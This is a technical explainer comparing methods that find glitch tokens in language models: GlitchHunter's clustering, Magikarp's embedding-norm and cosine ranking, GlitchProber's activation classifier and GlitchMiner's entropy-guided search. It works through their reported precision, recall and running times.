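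The random half had a recall of 39.27%, which is too low for a true half, which would contain 50% of the glitch tokens on average. The figure is consistent with a program that can draw the same token more than once. With a number of draws equal to half the vocabulary size, such a program would reach only 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39.3%, of the distinct tokens. A true random half would have come much closer to GlitchHunter's 63%.

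Testing randomly chosen tokens with the same amount of text is a fairer baseline than flagging tokens without testing them. GlitchHunter used 27% as much text as a full test. Testing a random 27% of the vocabulary would find about 27% of the glitch tokens, with the same perfect precision. Clustering finds more than twice as many, so embeddings do contain useful information about where to look. GlitchHunter still misses more than a third of the reference list, and its yield was low in a later test by Wu and colleagues.

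### Why the flagged tokens are so common

Li and colleagues also counted how often their flagged tokens occur in three datasets that developers use to train chat models. Alpaca-52k consists of instructions and answers, and the two ShareGPT datasets consist of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Averaged over the seven models, flagged tokens made up 3.39% of Alpaca-52k, 2.09% of the smaller ShareGPT dataset and 2.22% of the larger one. The tokens flagged for Vicuna-13B made up 6.68% of Alpaca-52k. Li and colleagues concluded that glitch tokens occur frequently in real data.

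If the lists consisted mainly of under-trained tokens, the shares should be close to zero. The counts in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* show how rare such tokens can be: in the OpenWebText collection, " petertodd" has a count of 29 and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" a count of 1. For three of the models, the published figures allow a comparison between the flagged tokens' share of the vocabulary and their share of the text:

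| Model | Flagged tokens | Share of vocabulary | Share of Alpaca-52k | Share of ShareGPT-90k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 349 | 0.7% | 1.26% | 0.94% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,015 | 3.2% | 3.07% | 3.16% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1,563 | 4.9% | 6.68% | 3.87% |

On average, then, flagged tokens were about as common as other vocabulary entries, and those for text-davinci-003 were more common. The 349 tokens on that model's list occurred 4.9 million times in the larger ShareGPT collection, an average of about 14,000 times each. Vicuna's developers trained it on ShareGPT conversations, so many of its supposed glitch tokens probably appeared very often in its training data.

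The claim that these lists contain many ordinary tokens is an inference, not a finding of the study. An average can mislead here because a few extremely common tokens, like ".[" in *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, can outweigh hundreds of rare ones. A list with a handful of such tokens could reach 2% of a collection even if all its other tokens were rare. The three collections also differ from the much larger body of text the models were first trained on.

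Examples of failures in the same paper also support the inference. The model text-davinci-003 did not repeat " Assuming", and Vicuna-13B spelled "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", as H-Y-P-E-R-I-O-N. Lack of training is an unlikely reason for that misspelling.

Li and colleagues removed common English words from one of the random methods on the grounds that such words aren't glitch tokens. This also removed correct flags, whose average number fell from 703 to 559, so about a fifth of the correctly flagged tokens in the sample were words that the filter recognised. The filter was broad, leaving only about 5,000 of the 16,000 draws for Llama-2-7B-chat, and some of what it removed can't have been common. Still, the reference list included tokens that looked enough like ordinary English for a word filter to discard them.

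## How Magikarp shortlists tokens by their weights and then prompts the model

GlitchHunter uses embeddings to find groups of similar tokens, while Land and Bartolo's Magikarp uses embeddings to score each token individually. Magikarp first checks the tokenizer and sets aside entries that a prompt can't test. It then ranks the remaining tokens by how little training their weights suggest they received, and prompts the model with the top 2%, which is the only step that requires inference.

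### Checking the tokenizer

To check whether a token is reachable, the program converts the token's number into text, passes the text back to the tokenizer, and compares the numbers. If the number is different, the token is unreachable. For example, if a tokenizer replaces every tab with spaces before it splits the text, no user input can produce a token that contains a tab. According to Land and Bartolo, unreachable tokens usually come from configuration errors, or from clashes between learned tokens and tokens that developers added by hand. Their work helped find and fix an error in the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models.

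Partial UTF-8 tokens can't be decoded to text and encoded back. UTF-8 stores "é" as two bytes, for example, and a token that holds only one of them has no text form. The program therefore excludes these tokens along with the unreachable ones. It recognises special tokens by their angle or square brackets and lists them separately. Some excluded tokens may still cause trouble, but a repetition prompt can't show it.

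The filter matters because entries that never reach the model look like clear examples of missing training. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the round-trip check to 291 repositories of open model weights, testing tokens alone and inside eight short phrases. They found input embeddings very close to zero in 92 repositories. In 25 of these, all the near-zero embeddings belonged to entries that failed the check.

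### Ranking by the length of the input embedding

The ranking depends on how a model stores its embeddings. Many models have one table for reading tokens and another for choosing the next token, and engineers call these tables untied. For such models, Magikarp uses the norm, or length, of the input embedding. If token i has the embedding (e₁, e₂, …, e_d), the norm is

‖eᵢ‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²).

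The shorter the embedding, the more suspicious the token. At each training step, weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one, and no update makes up for this if the token is absent from the text. If λ is the strength of the decay and ηₜ the learning rate at step t, its norm after T steps is

‖e(T)‖ = ‖e(0)‖ × (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ).

Liu and colleagues tested this formula on small models with 500 vocabulary entries that never occurred in training. The learning rate was 0.003 and the decay strength 0.1, so each step should multiply an unused embedding by 0.9997, leaving 41% of its original length after 3,000 steps. All 500 embeddings shrank as predicted. When the team switched off decay for the embeddings, or used a single table for input and output, the embeddings kept a normal length.

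The gap becomes much larger in a full-scale training run, which has far more steps. In OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model trained for about 1.2 million steps, Liu and colleagues found 251 near-zero input embeddings, 250 of which had norms between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, and every token that did occur had a norm of at least 0.11.

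Some developers no longer apply weight decay to embeddings. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later model from the OLMo project, describes turning it off because very small embeddings made training less stable. Without weight decay, unused input embeddings stay at their starting length. The indicator can still work if training makes the other embeddings longer, but the difference in length is likely to be much smaller.

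*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used padding as a baseline for what an untrained embedding looks like in a given model. Padding consists of extra rows at the end of the embedding table that no text can select. In Qwen3.8-27B, the 243 padding rows have a median norm of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. Of the 128 single-byte tokens that hold only part of a character, 13 had norms close to the padding, and these are the 13 byte values that valid UTF-8 never contains. The same 13 stood out in three other models, so missing training can be detected from the weights even in tokens that Magikarp has to leave out of its prompts.

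A norm is a poor measure of how much training a token received, however. In Qwen3.8-27B, Zhang and colleagues found that the median norm rises from 0.78 for tokens that make up about one in 180 million of the text to 1.11 for those that make up one in 5,600, then falls to 1.05 for the most common tokens. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same vocabulary, the decline begins at a much lower frequency, and the median drops from 0.96 to 0.79. Because of this decline, norms can't simply be converted into training counts, but it does little harm to a shortlist, since even these common tokens have norms far above the padding rows' 0.20.

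### Ranking by direction when the embeddings are shared

Other models are tied, meaning they use one table for both input and output. Liu and colleagues found reachable near-zero tokens in 67 of 190 untied repositories and in none of 101 tied ones. Tied models can also have under-trained tokens, but their embeddings don't shrink to near zero because output training changes them at every step.

To choose the next token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its internal state with that token's output embedding, number by number, and adding up the results. Training raises the correct token's score and lowers the others. A token that is never correct should therefore score as low as possible, whatever the text. The model can achieve this by keeping a constant component in its internal state and turning the embeddings of unused tokens in the opposite direction, so these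 embeddings end up pointing roughly the same way.

For tied models, Land and Bartolo measure how closely a token's embedding uᵢ follows that direction. They average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference ū, and calculate the cosine distance

d(i) = 1 − (uᵢ · ū) / (‖uᵢ‖ × ‖ū‖).

The distance is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 1 for embeddings at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Low values are suspicious. In an invented model whose embeddings have only two numbers, let the reference be (−2.5, 0):

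| Token | Embedding | Norm | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused token | (−4, 0) | 4.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary token | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Ranking by shortest norm would put the ordinary token first, but cosine distance puts the unused one first. Something similar happens in GPT-2, a tied model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many GPT-2 tokens with large output norms are rare, and that they include glitch tokens from the 2023 list.

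The cosine method requires someone to supply the reference tokens, usually padding rows and reserved placeholders. If a new family of tied models has no obvious set, a Magikarp user has to guess one, inspect the resulting ranking and correct the guess. A poor choice would distort the whole ranking.

Developers who train their own model can avoid the problem by adding dummy tokens that they never use. Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025), in *MUTANT*, did this to compare two tokenizers for Indian languages. They trained tied models of about a billion parameters and looked for tokens close to the average dummy token. Their own tokenizer, which uses the last tenth of its vocabulary for phrases of several words, produced far fewer such tokens than ordinary BPE. They treated closeness to the dummy tokens as the sign of a glitch token and reported no prompt test, so they compared only candidate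 glitch tokens.

### Prompting the top 2%

Magikarp then tests the candidates with three prompts that use repetition to make the token a very likely continuation. For each prompt, it measures the probability that the model gives to the correct token, rather than scoring a written answer. If the highest of the three probabilities is below 1%, Land and Bartolo count the token as confirmed.

This rule is strict. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 3% and a wrong word 40%, it will write the wrong word at temperature zero and fail an ordinary repetition probe, but Magikarp won't confirm the token. A list of confirmed tokens should therefore be shorter than a list of every token the model repeats wrongly.

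Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-2 may have seen the string a few times in training, or it may handle the token badly without falling below the 1% threshold.

#### How much the shortlist misses

To find out what the 2% limit costs, Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens of OLMo.

| Tokens | Prompted | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
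|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| Rest of the vocabulary | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |
| Total | 49,575 | 191 | 0.4% |

The shortlist has a recall of 92% (175 of 191) and reduces the number of prompts by 98%, from 148,725 to 2,979. A random 2% of the vocabulary would have contained only about four of the 191 tokens. The paper's main results table gives 178 confirmed tokens for OLMo instead of 175, which would make recall 93%. In the appendix's comparison of indicators, the input norm finds 175 and a version of cosine distance finds 178, so the two figures probably come from different rankings.

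This is good evidence that weights help identify which tokens to test, but it comes from one model with few failures. Recall can't stay this high if more than 2% of a vocabulary fails. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, 16,884 tokens, nearly 7% of the vocabulary, fail the repetition probe of Tang and colleagues. A 2% shortlist would hold fewer than 5,000 tokens, so even a perfect ranking would find at most 29% of these failures. Magikarp's stricter rule would presumably confirm fewer tokens than that probe flags, but the shortlist alone can't show how many failures lie outside it.

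The 92% also measures only whether the ranking finds tokens that the prompts would confirm. It doesn't measure whether the prompts are right.

#### What the other candidates are

Across the models that Land and Bartolo tested, the prompts typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates, or 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Some models fell outside this range, such as GPT-NeoX, where the prompts confirmed about 1% of the candidates.

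Much of this variation follows from the fixed size of the shortlist. If only 0.2% of a vocabulary is badly trained, at least nine in ten candidates on a 2% shortlist should pass, because they are just the next rarest tokens and the model has seen them often enough to copy. A low share of confirmed candidates can therefore result from a model having few glitch tokens rather than from a poor ranking.

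Other candidates pass only because the prompts are so repetitive and the cut-off so strict. A token can also fail even if the model understands it. For example, a model with a strong preference for English may translate a foreign word instead of repeating it, which gives the original token a low probability. A model may also output the version of a token without its leading space. The three prompts differ partly to compensate for these problems.

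The composition of the shortlist also varies with the vocabulary. Chizhov and colleagues ran the Magikarp software on three models for computer code in 2026 and sorted the lowest-ranked 2% of each vocabulary by type:

| Type of token | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | CodeGemma 7B | StarCoder2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Latin words or characters | 92.9% | 60.9% | 2.6% |
| Variable or function names | 0.1% | 1.2% | 44.0% |
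| Punctuation | 4.1% | 10.2% | 12.2% |
| Other Latin words | 2.2% | 9.5% | 24.7% |

The remaining candidates are numbers, special tokens, words in capitals and unclassified strings. The first two models have large vocabularies that cover many languages, while StarCoder2 has only 49,000 entries, mostly for code. Chizhov and colleagues call all these tokens under-trained, but they used only the ranking for this table. If these models resemble the ones Land and Bartolo tested, they could repeat at least half of the tokens in each column.

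### Using the test to improve a tokenizer

Chizhov and colleagues did prompt the models in their main experiment, where they used Magikarp to judge a change to BPE. Instead of ranking pairs by their frequency F alone, their best version ranks them by

F × log R × L,

where R is the number of code repositories that contain the pair and L the number of programming languages. A pair that occurs a million times in a single repository scores zero, because log 1 is 0. A pair that is less frequent but widely used can overtake it.

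They trained a tokenizer with each rule and then a small language model with each tokenizer. Every model had three reserved tokens that never occurred in training and served as the reference for cosine distance. The program prompted each model with 646 candidates. It confirmed 640 for ordinary BPE but only 44 for the best new version. The 44 included the leftover fragments "OOLEAN" (from "BOOLEAN") and "trieve" (from "retrieve").

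The first number is probably too low. When 99% of the candidates fail, the shortlist almost certainly misses other tokens that would fail, probably including those ranked just below the cutoff. The new rule may therefore have removed more glitch tokens than the published difference of 596.

Another experiment supports the ranking without using prompts. Chizhov and colleagues removed tokens from the ordinary BPE vocabulary, starting with those that looked least trained, and measured how compactly the tokenizer could encode text. The first 2,000 removals made no difference. With the improved tokenizers, compression got worse after as few as 100 removals. This shows that the low-ranked tokens in ordinary BPE were useless for encoding text, although a useless token isn't necessarily a glitch token.

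### Closed models

For closed models, Land and Bartolo had no weights to rank tokens by, so they started from strings that were already suspect. They also lacked the model's probabilities and could not apply the 1% rule, so they had to judge written replies. Their prompt about a list of passwords suits this because a password has to be copied exactly, which gives the model no good reason to correct its spelling or translate it.

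A failure in such a test is useful evidence, especially if the model handles similar strings correctly. A success is harder to interpret, as when strings from Claude 2's tokenizer had no effect on Claude 3. If the newer tokenizer splits those strings into several common pieces, the test never gave the model a suspicious token. The method also cannot estimate recall, because the tester sees neither the whole vocabulary nor a ranking of it.

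### Detection without inference

Magikarp ranks tokens quickly because it only has to read a table of their embeddings. Zhang and colleagues obtained the embeddings of MiniMax-M3.1-Flash by downloading only 4.9 gigabytes of its files. The ranking produces a shortlist, and Magikarp then prompts the model to test the tokens on it.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes a detector of this kind that uses only the output table. It begins with singular value decomposition, a standard way to rewrite a table W as a product of three simpler ones, W = USVᵀ. This amounts to choosing new axes for the embeddings, ordered by how much of the table's content lies along each. The Weighted Projection Score of token v is

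WPS(v) = S₁|U_v1| + S₂|U_v2| + … + S_d|U_vd|.

Each term is the size of the token's output embedding along one of the new axes. The score is therefore another measure of length. An embedding with coordinates 3 and 4 on two such axes has a norm of 5 and a score of 7. Miyashita flags every token whose score is more than two standard deviations below the average:

| Model | Average score | Threshold | Candidates | Share of vocabulary |
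|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.95 | 4.07 | 9,819 | 4.88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.58 | 43.93 | 5,543 | 2.17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.23 | 18.62 | 5,885 | 3.87% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the lowest-scoring tokens are reserved entries at the end of the vocabulary. Many strings from Chinese lottery spam score only a little higher, as does a token that Chinese and Japanese users already knew as a glitch. For Gemma-2-2B, the lowest-scoring tokens are mainly single characters, control characters and duplicates of the symbol for unreadable text. Miyashita doubts that these are glitch tokens in the usual sense. A round-trip check would probably have removed some of them.

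Miyashita has not measured the detector's precision or recall, and describes the threshold as a rule of thumb. Results from other models suggest that the length of an output embedding is a weak signal. Liu and colleagues examined 979 reachable tokens with near-zero input embeddings, and 92% of them had output embeddings at least 0.3 times the median length for the vocabulary. Some of these could still fall below Miyashita's threshold, but they stand out much less in the output table than in the input table. In Qwen3.8-27B, Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between a token's frequency and the length of its output embedding. In GPT-2, many glitch tokens have long embeddings, so a search for low scores would tend to miss them. Land and Bartolo avoid this last problem by using direction instead of length, but their method requires a set of known unused tokens.

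The most direct way to find unused tokens is to count them in the training data, because a count of zero establishes that a token is untrained, which the norms and directions of weights can only suggest. Usually only the developers can do this count. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a model with 120 billion parameters, describes one over a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. A large group of tokens never occurred. Some were the native numerals of Indian scripts, because the source texts used the digits 0 to 9 even in Indian-language passages. Others were tokens for tab indentation and Windows line endings, which the developers had removed when they standardised the format of the code. After they added code from operating-system kernels, firmware and similar projects, where these characters are normal, all the missing code tokens occurred in the data. The report recommends repeating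 the count before training whenever the tokenizer or the cleaning of the data changes.

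## How GlitchProber classifies tokens from the model's activations

Magikarp ranks tokens by their embeddings, which are the same for every prompt. GlitchProber, which Zhang and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology released in 2024, instead examines activations, the values the model computes while processing a prompt that contains the token. It probes a tenth of the vocabulary, trains a classifier on the results, and uses the classifier to choose which other tokens to probe.

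### What the program records

A model generates its reply one token at a time, and each new token requires a forward pass, which is one run through all the model's layers. GlitchProber records three kinds of values during the first pass, which processes the whole prompt.

The first kind is attention patterns. Each layer has several attention heads, which determine how much the current position in the text draws on each position up to that point. A head computes a list of numbers q for the current position and a list k for every position it can draw on. The weight of position j is

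aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d),

where d is the length of the lists. The weights add up to 1. If q · k / √d is 2, 1 and 0 for three positions, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The gate and data values come from the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every position separately. It multiplies its input x by two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂:

gate = σ(xW₁) and data = xW₂.

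The function σ turns the first result into gate values, some of which are close to zero. The layer then multiplies each data value by the matching gate value, so a data value of 3 with a gate value of 0.1 becomes 0.3. Each of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B-chat has 11,008 gate values and 11,008 data values.

### How the activations differ

In a preliminary study, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-chat's activations for the 6,425 tokens it had failed to repeat with its activations for an equal number of randomly chosen tokens it had repeated correctly.

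In some attention heads, the weights for normal tokens were mostly low, while those for glitch tokens were distributed more irregularly. The contrast was sharper in Qwen-7B-Chat, where the weights lay mainly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. The gate and data values of normal tokens clustered densely, while those of glitch tokens were widely scattered.

*GlitchProber* compared layers using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the values in one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. The distance between {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, for example, is 2. The differences between glitch and normal tokens were largest in the last 13 layers, 19 to 31. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement on Mistral-7B-Instruct and also found that the gap widened towards the output. The gap was larger in the gate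 and data values than in the attention components.

However, the distance depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every value in a layer doubles the distance, even though the two groups overlap as much as before. A large distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier can separate individual tokens.

### From a sample to a classifier

The detector works in six steps:

1. Draw a random 10% of the vocabulary, or 3,200 tokens for Llama-2-7B-chat.
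2. Send the repetition prompt for each sampled token, record the activations of the first pass, and label the token "glitch" or "normal" according to the reply.
3. Compress each token's activations to 75 numbers.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers and the labels.
5. Run one forward pass for every remaining token, compress its activations in the same way, and classify it.
6. Send the repetition prompt again for every token classified as a glitch, and flag only those that fail.

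GlitchProber reads layers 19 to 28 of Llama-2-7B-chat. Zhang and colleagues left out the last three layers because changing values so close to the output made their repair method less effective, but that reason doesn't apply to detection. For a single position, the ten layers produce more than 220,000 gate and data values, plus the attention weights. Without compression, the program exceeded the server's 250 gigabytes of memory.

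GlitchProber compresses the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the sampled tokens differ most and describes each token by its position along them. This method ignores the labels, so the 75 numbers may not capture a small but consistent difference between glitch and normal tokens if all tokens vary widely for other reasons.

The classifier is a support vector machine. It looks for a boundary that separates the two groups of training examples with as wide a margin as possible, while tolerating some examples on the wrong side. For a new token x, it calculates

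f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

where yᵢ is +1 if training example xᵢ is a glitch token and −1 if it is normal. K measures how similar the two tokens are, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. A positive result means "glitch". Zhang and colleagues chose a K based on third powers, which allows a curved boundary.

### Where the labels come from

Zhang and colleagues describe the sample as "manually labeled" in their introduction, but in their method section and printed algorithm, the labels come from the repetition prompt. The procedure has no step in which a person reads a reply and judges the token.

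The labels therefore depend on the wording of one prompt, a kind of test that Wu and colleagues call "fragile". They left GlitchProber out of their comparison because it needs labelled examples. Fan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat with a slightly different prompt, which said "string" instead of "token" and supplied the start of the reply. They excluded 229 entries unsuited to the test and found 4,743 failures, compared with 6,425 for the first prompt. Even if all 229 were among those 6,425, at least 1,453 tokens that failed the first prompt passed the second. In Gemma-2b-it, failures rose from about 28,000 to 29,831, so the new wording wasn't easier for both models.

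The preliminary study covered the whole vocabulary, including 224 entries that Fan and colleagues classified as unreachable. The labels for these entries don't describe the intended tokens, because the model's replies show how it handles other tokens with the same text.

A classifier can tolerate some random errors in its labels, but it learns consistent errors as part of the pattern. Suppose 100 tokens in a vocabulary fail under every wording of the prompt and 60 fail only under the chosen one. A 10% sample would contain about ten of the first group and six of the second, all labeled "glitch", so the classifier would learn to detect both. If it then found 60 tokens from the first group and 36 from the second, the final check would confirm all 96 because it uses the same prompt. Precision would be 100% by the program's own standard, but 62.5% if a glitch token has to fail under every wording.

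The labels also miss tokens that fail only in other tasks. In the ten models that Tang and colleagues tested, 207,604 tokens failed the repetition or spelling probe, but 61,525 of them passed the repetition probe. GlitchProber would treat these as examples of normal tokens. The final check can't correct this because it tests only repetition, and only on tokens the classifier has marked as glitches.

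### Precision and recall

To combine precision and recall in one figure, Zhang and colleagues use the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect detector and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. In the main evaluation, GlitchProber had a precision of 100% on all five models. Its recall ranged from 60% to 69% and averaged 64.47%. These averages give an F1 of 0.78, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 0.86.

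The higher figure matches a separate experiment that measured the effect of the final check, which raised the average F1 from about 0.52 to 0.86. At 100% precision, an F1 of 0.86 requires a recall of about 75%, which none of the models reached in the main evaluation. A larger sample might explain the difference.

This experiment also makes it possible to work out how accurate the classifier is on its own. The final check removes only tokens that pass the repetition prompt, so it raises precision and leaves recall unchanged. For the four models other than Llama-2-7B-chat, the scores imply the following:

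| Model | Share of vocabulary failing the prompt | F1 with check | F1 without check | Precision without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.7% | 0.87 | 0.54 | 42% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 10.9% | 0.81 | 0.42 | 31% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 12.7% | 0.87 | 0.45 | 32% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 20.2% | 0.89 | 0.55 | 42% |

Tokens picked at random would have a precision equal to the share in the second column. The classifier's precision is two to five times that, so the activations contain useful information. But the model can correctly repeat more than half of the tokens that the classifier marks as glitches, so the perfect precision comes entirely from the final check.

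GlitchHunter had an average recall of 26.52% in the same evaluation, compared with 63% in its developers' tests. The longer reference list may account for much of the drop. If GlitchHunter flagged the same 1,494 tokens for Llama-2-7B-chat as before, and all of them were among the 6,425, its recall would be 23%.

### Running time

Zhang and colleagues state that GlitchProber takes about 40% less time than earlier methods. Their measurements vary much more than this suggests:

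| Model | Full test | GlitchHunter | GlitchProber | Time saved over GlitchHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 620 min | 74 min | 62 min | 17% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 651 min | 64 min | 43 min | 34% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 2,228 min | 721 min | 93 min | 87% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 3,575 min | 681 min | 97 min | 86% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 974 min | 825 min | 141 min | 83% |

GlitchProber's times average 87 minutes, slightly less than the published average of 89. Some of the times are hard to reconcile with each other. GlitchProber took 0.12 seconds per vocabulary entry on Llama-2-7B-chat but only 0.04 on Qwen-7B-Chat, a slightly larger model, although the full test took about one second per entry on both.

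GlitchProber saves computation by skipping most of the text generation. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reply in the full test averages 20 tokens, which takes about 20 forward passes, and the classifier needs only the first. They put the reduction at 95%, but this leaves out the sample and the final check, which both require complete replies. For Qwen-7B-Chat, a full repetition test would take about three million passes. GlitchProber needs 152,000 first passes and another 289,000 to complete the replies for the sample. Judging from its estimated precision, the classifier marks about 52,000 tokens as glitches, and checking these takes another million passes. In total, GlitchProber needs about half as many passes as the full test.

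Measurements with different sample sizes point to a similar saving. They come from *hyperparameters choice*, a page on the GlitchProber project's website, and apply to Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Sample | Recall | F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.22% | 0.818 | 61 min 38 s |
| 30% | 74.57% | 0.854 | 74 min 30 s |
| 70% | 78.12% | 0.877 | 100 min 41 s |

The recall figures probably cover only tokens outside the sample. With a 70% sample, the program finds about 70% of the glitch tokens before it uses the classifier. If the 78.12% recall for that sample size included these, the classifier would have found only 27% of the rest, despite having by far the most training data. The printed algorithm also leaves the sampled tokens out of its final list. Adding them would give a total recall of about 72%, 82% and 93% for the three sample sizes.

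Adding another 10% of the vocabulary to the sample takes about six and a half more minutes. At that rate, labelling every token would take about two hours and would find every token that fails the prompt. The published full test took more than ten hours, partly because it included spelling and length tasks that GlitchProber doesn't perform. The standard setting therefore saves about an hour on this model compared with a full test that uses the same repetition prompt, but it misses more than a quarter of the glitch tokens.

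A different prompt could remove the need for a classifier. When Wu and colleagues test a token, they write the start of the model's reply themselves, so that the next token should be the one the model was asked to repeat. One forward pass is then enough to check whether the model gives that token the highest probability. GlitchProber already runs one pass for every token in the vocabulary, but uses it to predict the result of a repetition test. With a prompt like Wu and colleagues', the same pass could run the test directly.

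### Repair

GlitchProber can also try to repair glitch tokens by adjusting selected gate and data values while the model runs. Zhang and colleagues report an average repair rate of 50.06%. Tang and colleagues later found an average of 24.63% over ten models, counting a token as repaired only if it passed all three probes. The adjustments slow the model down. Fan and colleagues measured 11.82 tokens per second on Llama-2-7B-chat with a simple version of the method, compared with 66.30 for the unmodified model.

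## How GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model uncertain

GlitchProber has to probe thousands of randomly chosen tokens before its classifier can identify glitch tokens. GlitchMiner, which Wu and colleagues published in March 2026, instead starts from a single token and uses the model's output to decide which tokens to test next. The method assumes that a glitch token makes the model's output uncertain.

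### Measuring uncertainty

GlitchMiner asks the model to repeat a string and writes the beginning of the reply itself: "Sure, the string is:", followed by an opening quotation mark. One forward pass then gives each token's probability of coming next, and Wu and colleagues summarise these probabilities by their entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a confident model gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each. The entropy is

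H = −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.17.

If the model is undecided and gives all four tokens 25%, the entropy is

H = −(4 × 0.25 ln 0.25) = 1.39.

The highest possible entropy is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.4 for Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. The model would reach it only if it assigned every token the same probability.

Magikarp's prompts would not have worked as well for this purpose because they contain the token several times. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mining Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Discrete Optimization*, the first version of the paper, that this repetition adds computation and makes it harder to calculate precisely how the output depends on the token's embedding, a calculation the search relies on.

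### One step of the search

Calculating the exact entropy for every token would take one forward pass per token, as much work as testing the whole vocabulary with one template. GlitchMiner therefore estimates most of the values. For its current token c, it calculates the entropy and the gradient g, a list of numbers that gives the rate at which the entropy would change if each number in the embedding changed slightly. The estimate for another token t is

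Ĥ(t) = H(c) + g · (eₜ − e_c),

where eₜ and e_c are the two embeddings. One gradient is enough to produce estimates for any number of tokens. Each step of the search then works as follows:

1. Find the 32 untested tokens whose embeddings are closest to that of the current token.
2. Estimate the entropy of each from the gradient.
3. Test the eight tokens with the highest estimates, and flag those that fail.
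4. Calculate the actual entropy of these eight, and make the highest one the new current token.

Testing 2,000 tokens takes 250 steps. Before the first step, the program removes special, undecodable and unreachable tokens, as Magikarp does.

In an invented model whose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token has the embedding (0.2, 0.1), an entropy of 2.0 and a gradient of (3, −1).

| Token | Embedding | Calculation | Estimated entropy |
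|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.1) | 2.0 + 3 × 0.1 | 2.3 |
| B | (0.2, 0.3) | 2.0 − 1 × 0.2 | 1.8 |
| C | (0.4, 0.0) | 2.0 + 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 | 2.7 |
| D | (4.2, 0.1) | 2.0 + 3 × 4 | 14.0 |

With a neighbourhood of three tokens and a batch of two, the program would consider A, B and C, then test C and A. If their actual entropies were 2.4 for C and 2.6 for A, the search would continue from A, even though C had the higher estimate.

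### Why the estimate holds only nearby

The estimated entropy of 14 for token D is impossible in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The formula extends the gradient at the current token in a straight line, but the true entropy rises and falls as the embedding changes. The estimate is therefore close for nearby tokens but can be wrong by any amount for distant ones like D. A search for the highest estimate in the whole vocabulary would favour the tokens with the largest errors.

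Researchers had already used such estimates to search for prompts. AutoPrompt, on which Wu and colleagues built their method, and GCG, which finds text that makes models break their safety rules, both draw candidates from the whole vocabulary and test large batches to make up for poor estimates. GlitchMiner instead restricts candidates to a small neighbourhood. When Wu and colleagues removed this restriction, the program found far fewer glitch tokens. Larger neighbourhoods also generally made the results worse. In the 2024 experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, a very small neighbourhood lowered the yield too, because the search did not explore enough.

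The batch size seems to matter less. In 2024 the best value differed between models, from four for Llama-3.1-8B to 16 for Gemma-2-2B. In the 2026 experiments, results were fairly stable across batch sizes, and even testing one token per step worked.

GlitchMiner never tests a token twice, so once it has worked through a region, the 32 nearest untested tokens lie farther away and the estimates for them become less reliable.

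GlitchMiner still relies to some extent on patterns in the embeddings, although Wu and colleagues present it as an alternative to detectors that do. Its search moves between neighbours, so it works best if glitch tokens lie near one another, which is the assumption behind GlitchHunter. In the main experiments, the search also started from the token with the shortest embedding, and a short embedding is Magikarp's main warning sign. This choice probably matters little, since random starting points gave similar results for most models.

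### Confident mistakes

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, regardless of which token is correct. If the 97% in the first calculation goes to a wrong token, the entropy is still 0.17. The model can also have high entropy and still repeat the token correctly. For example, if it gives 28% to the correct token and 24% to each of three others, the entropy is 1.38.

The 2023 hand search found likely examples of both uncertain and confident failures. GPT-3's replies to " guiActiveUn" varied even at temperature zero, which suggests high entropy. ChatGPT gave "website" for "bsite", which may well have been a confident mistake, with low entropy.

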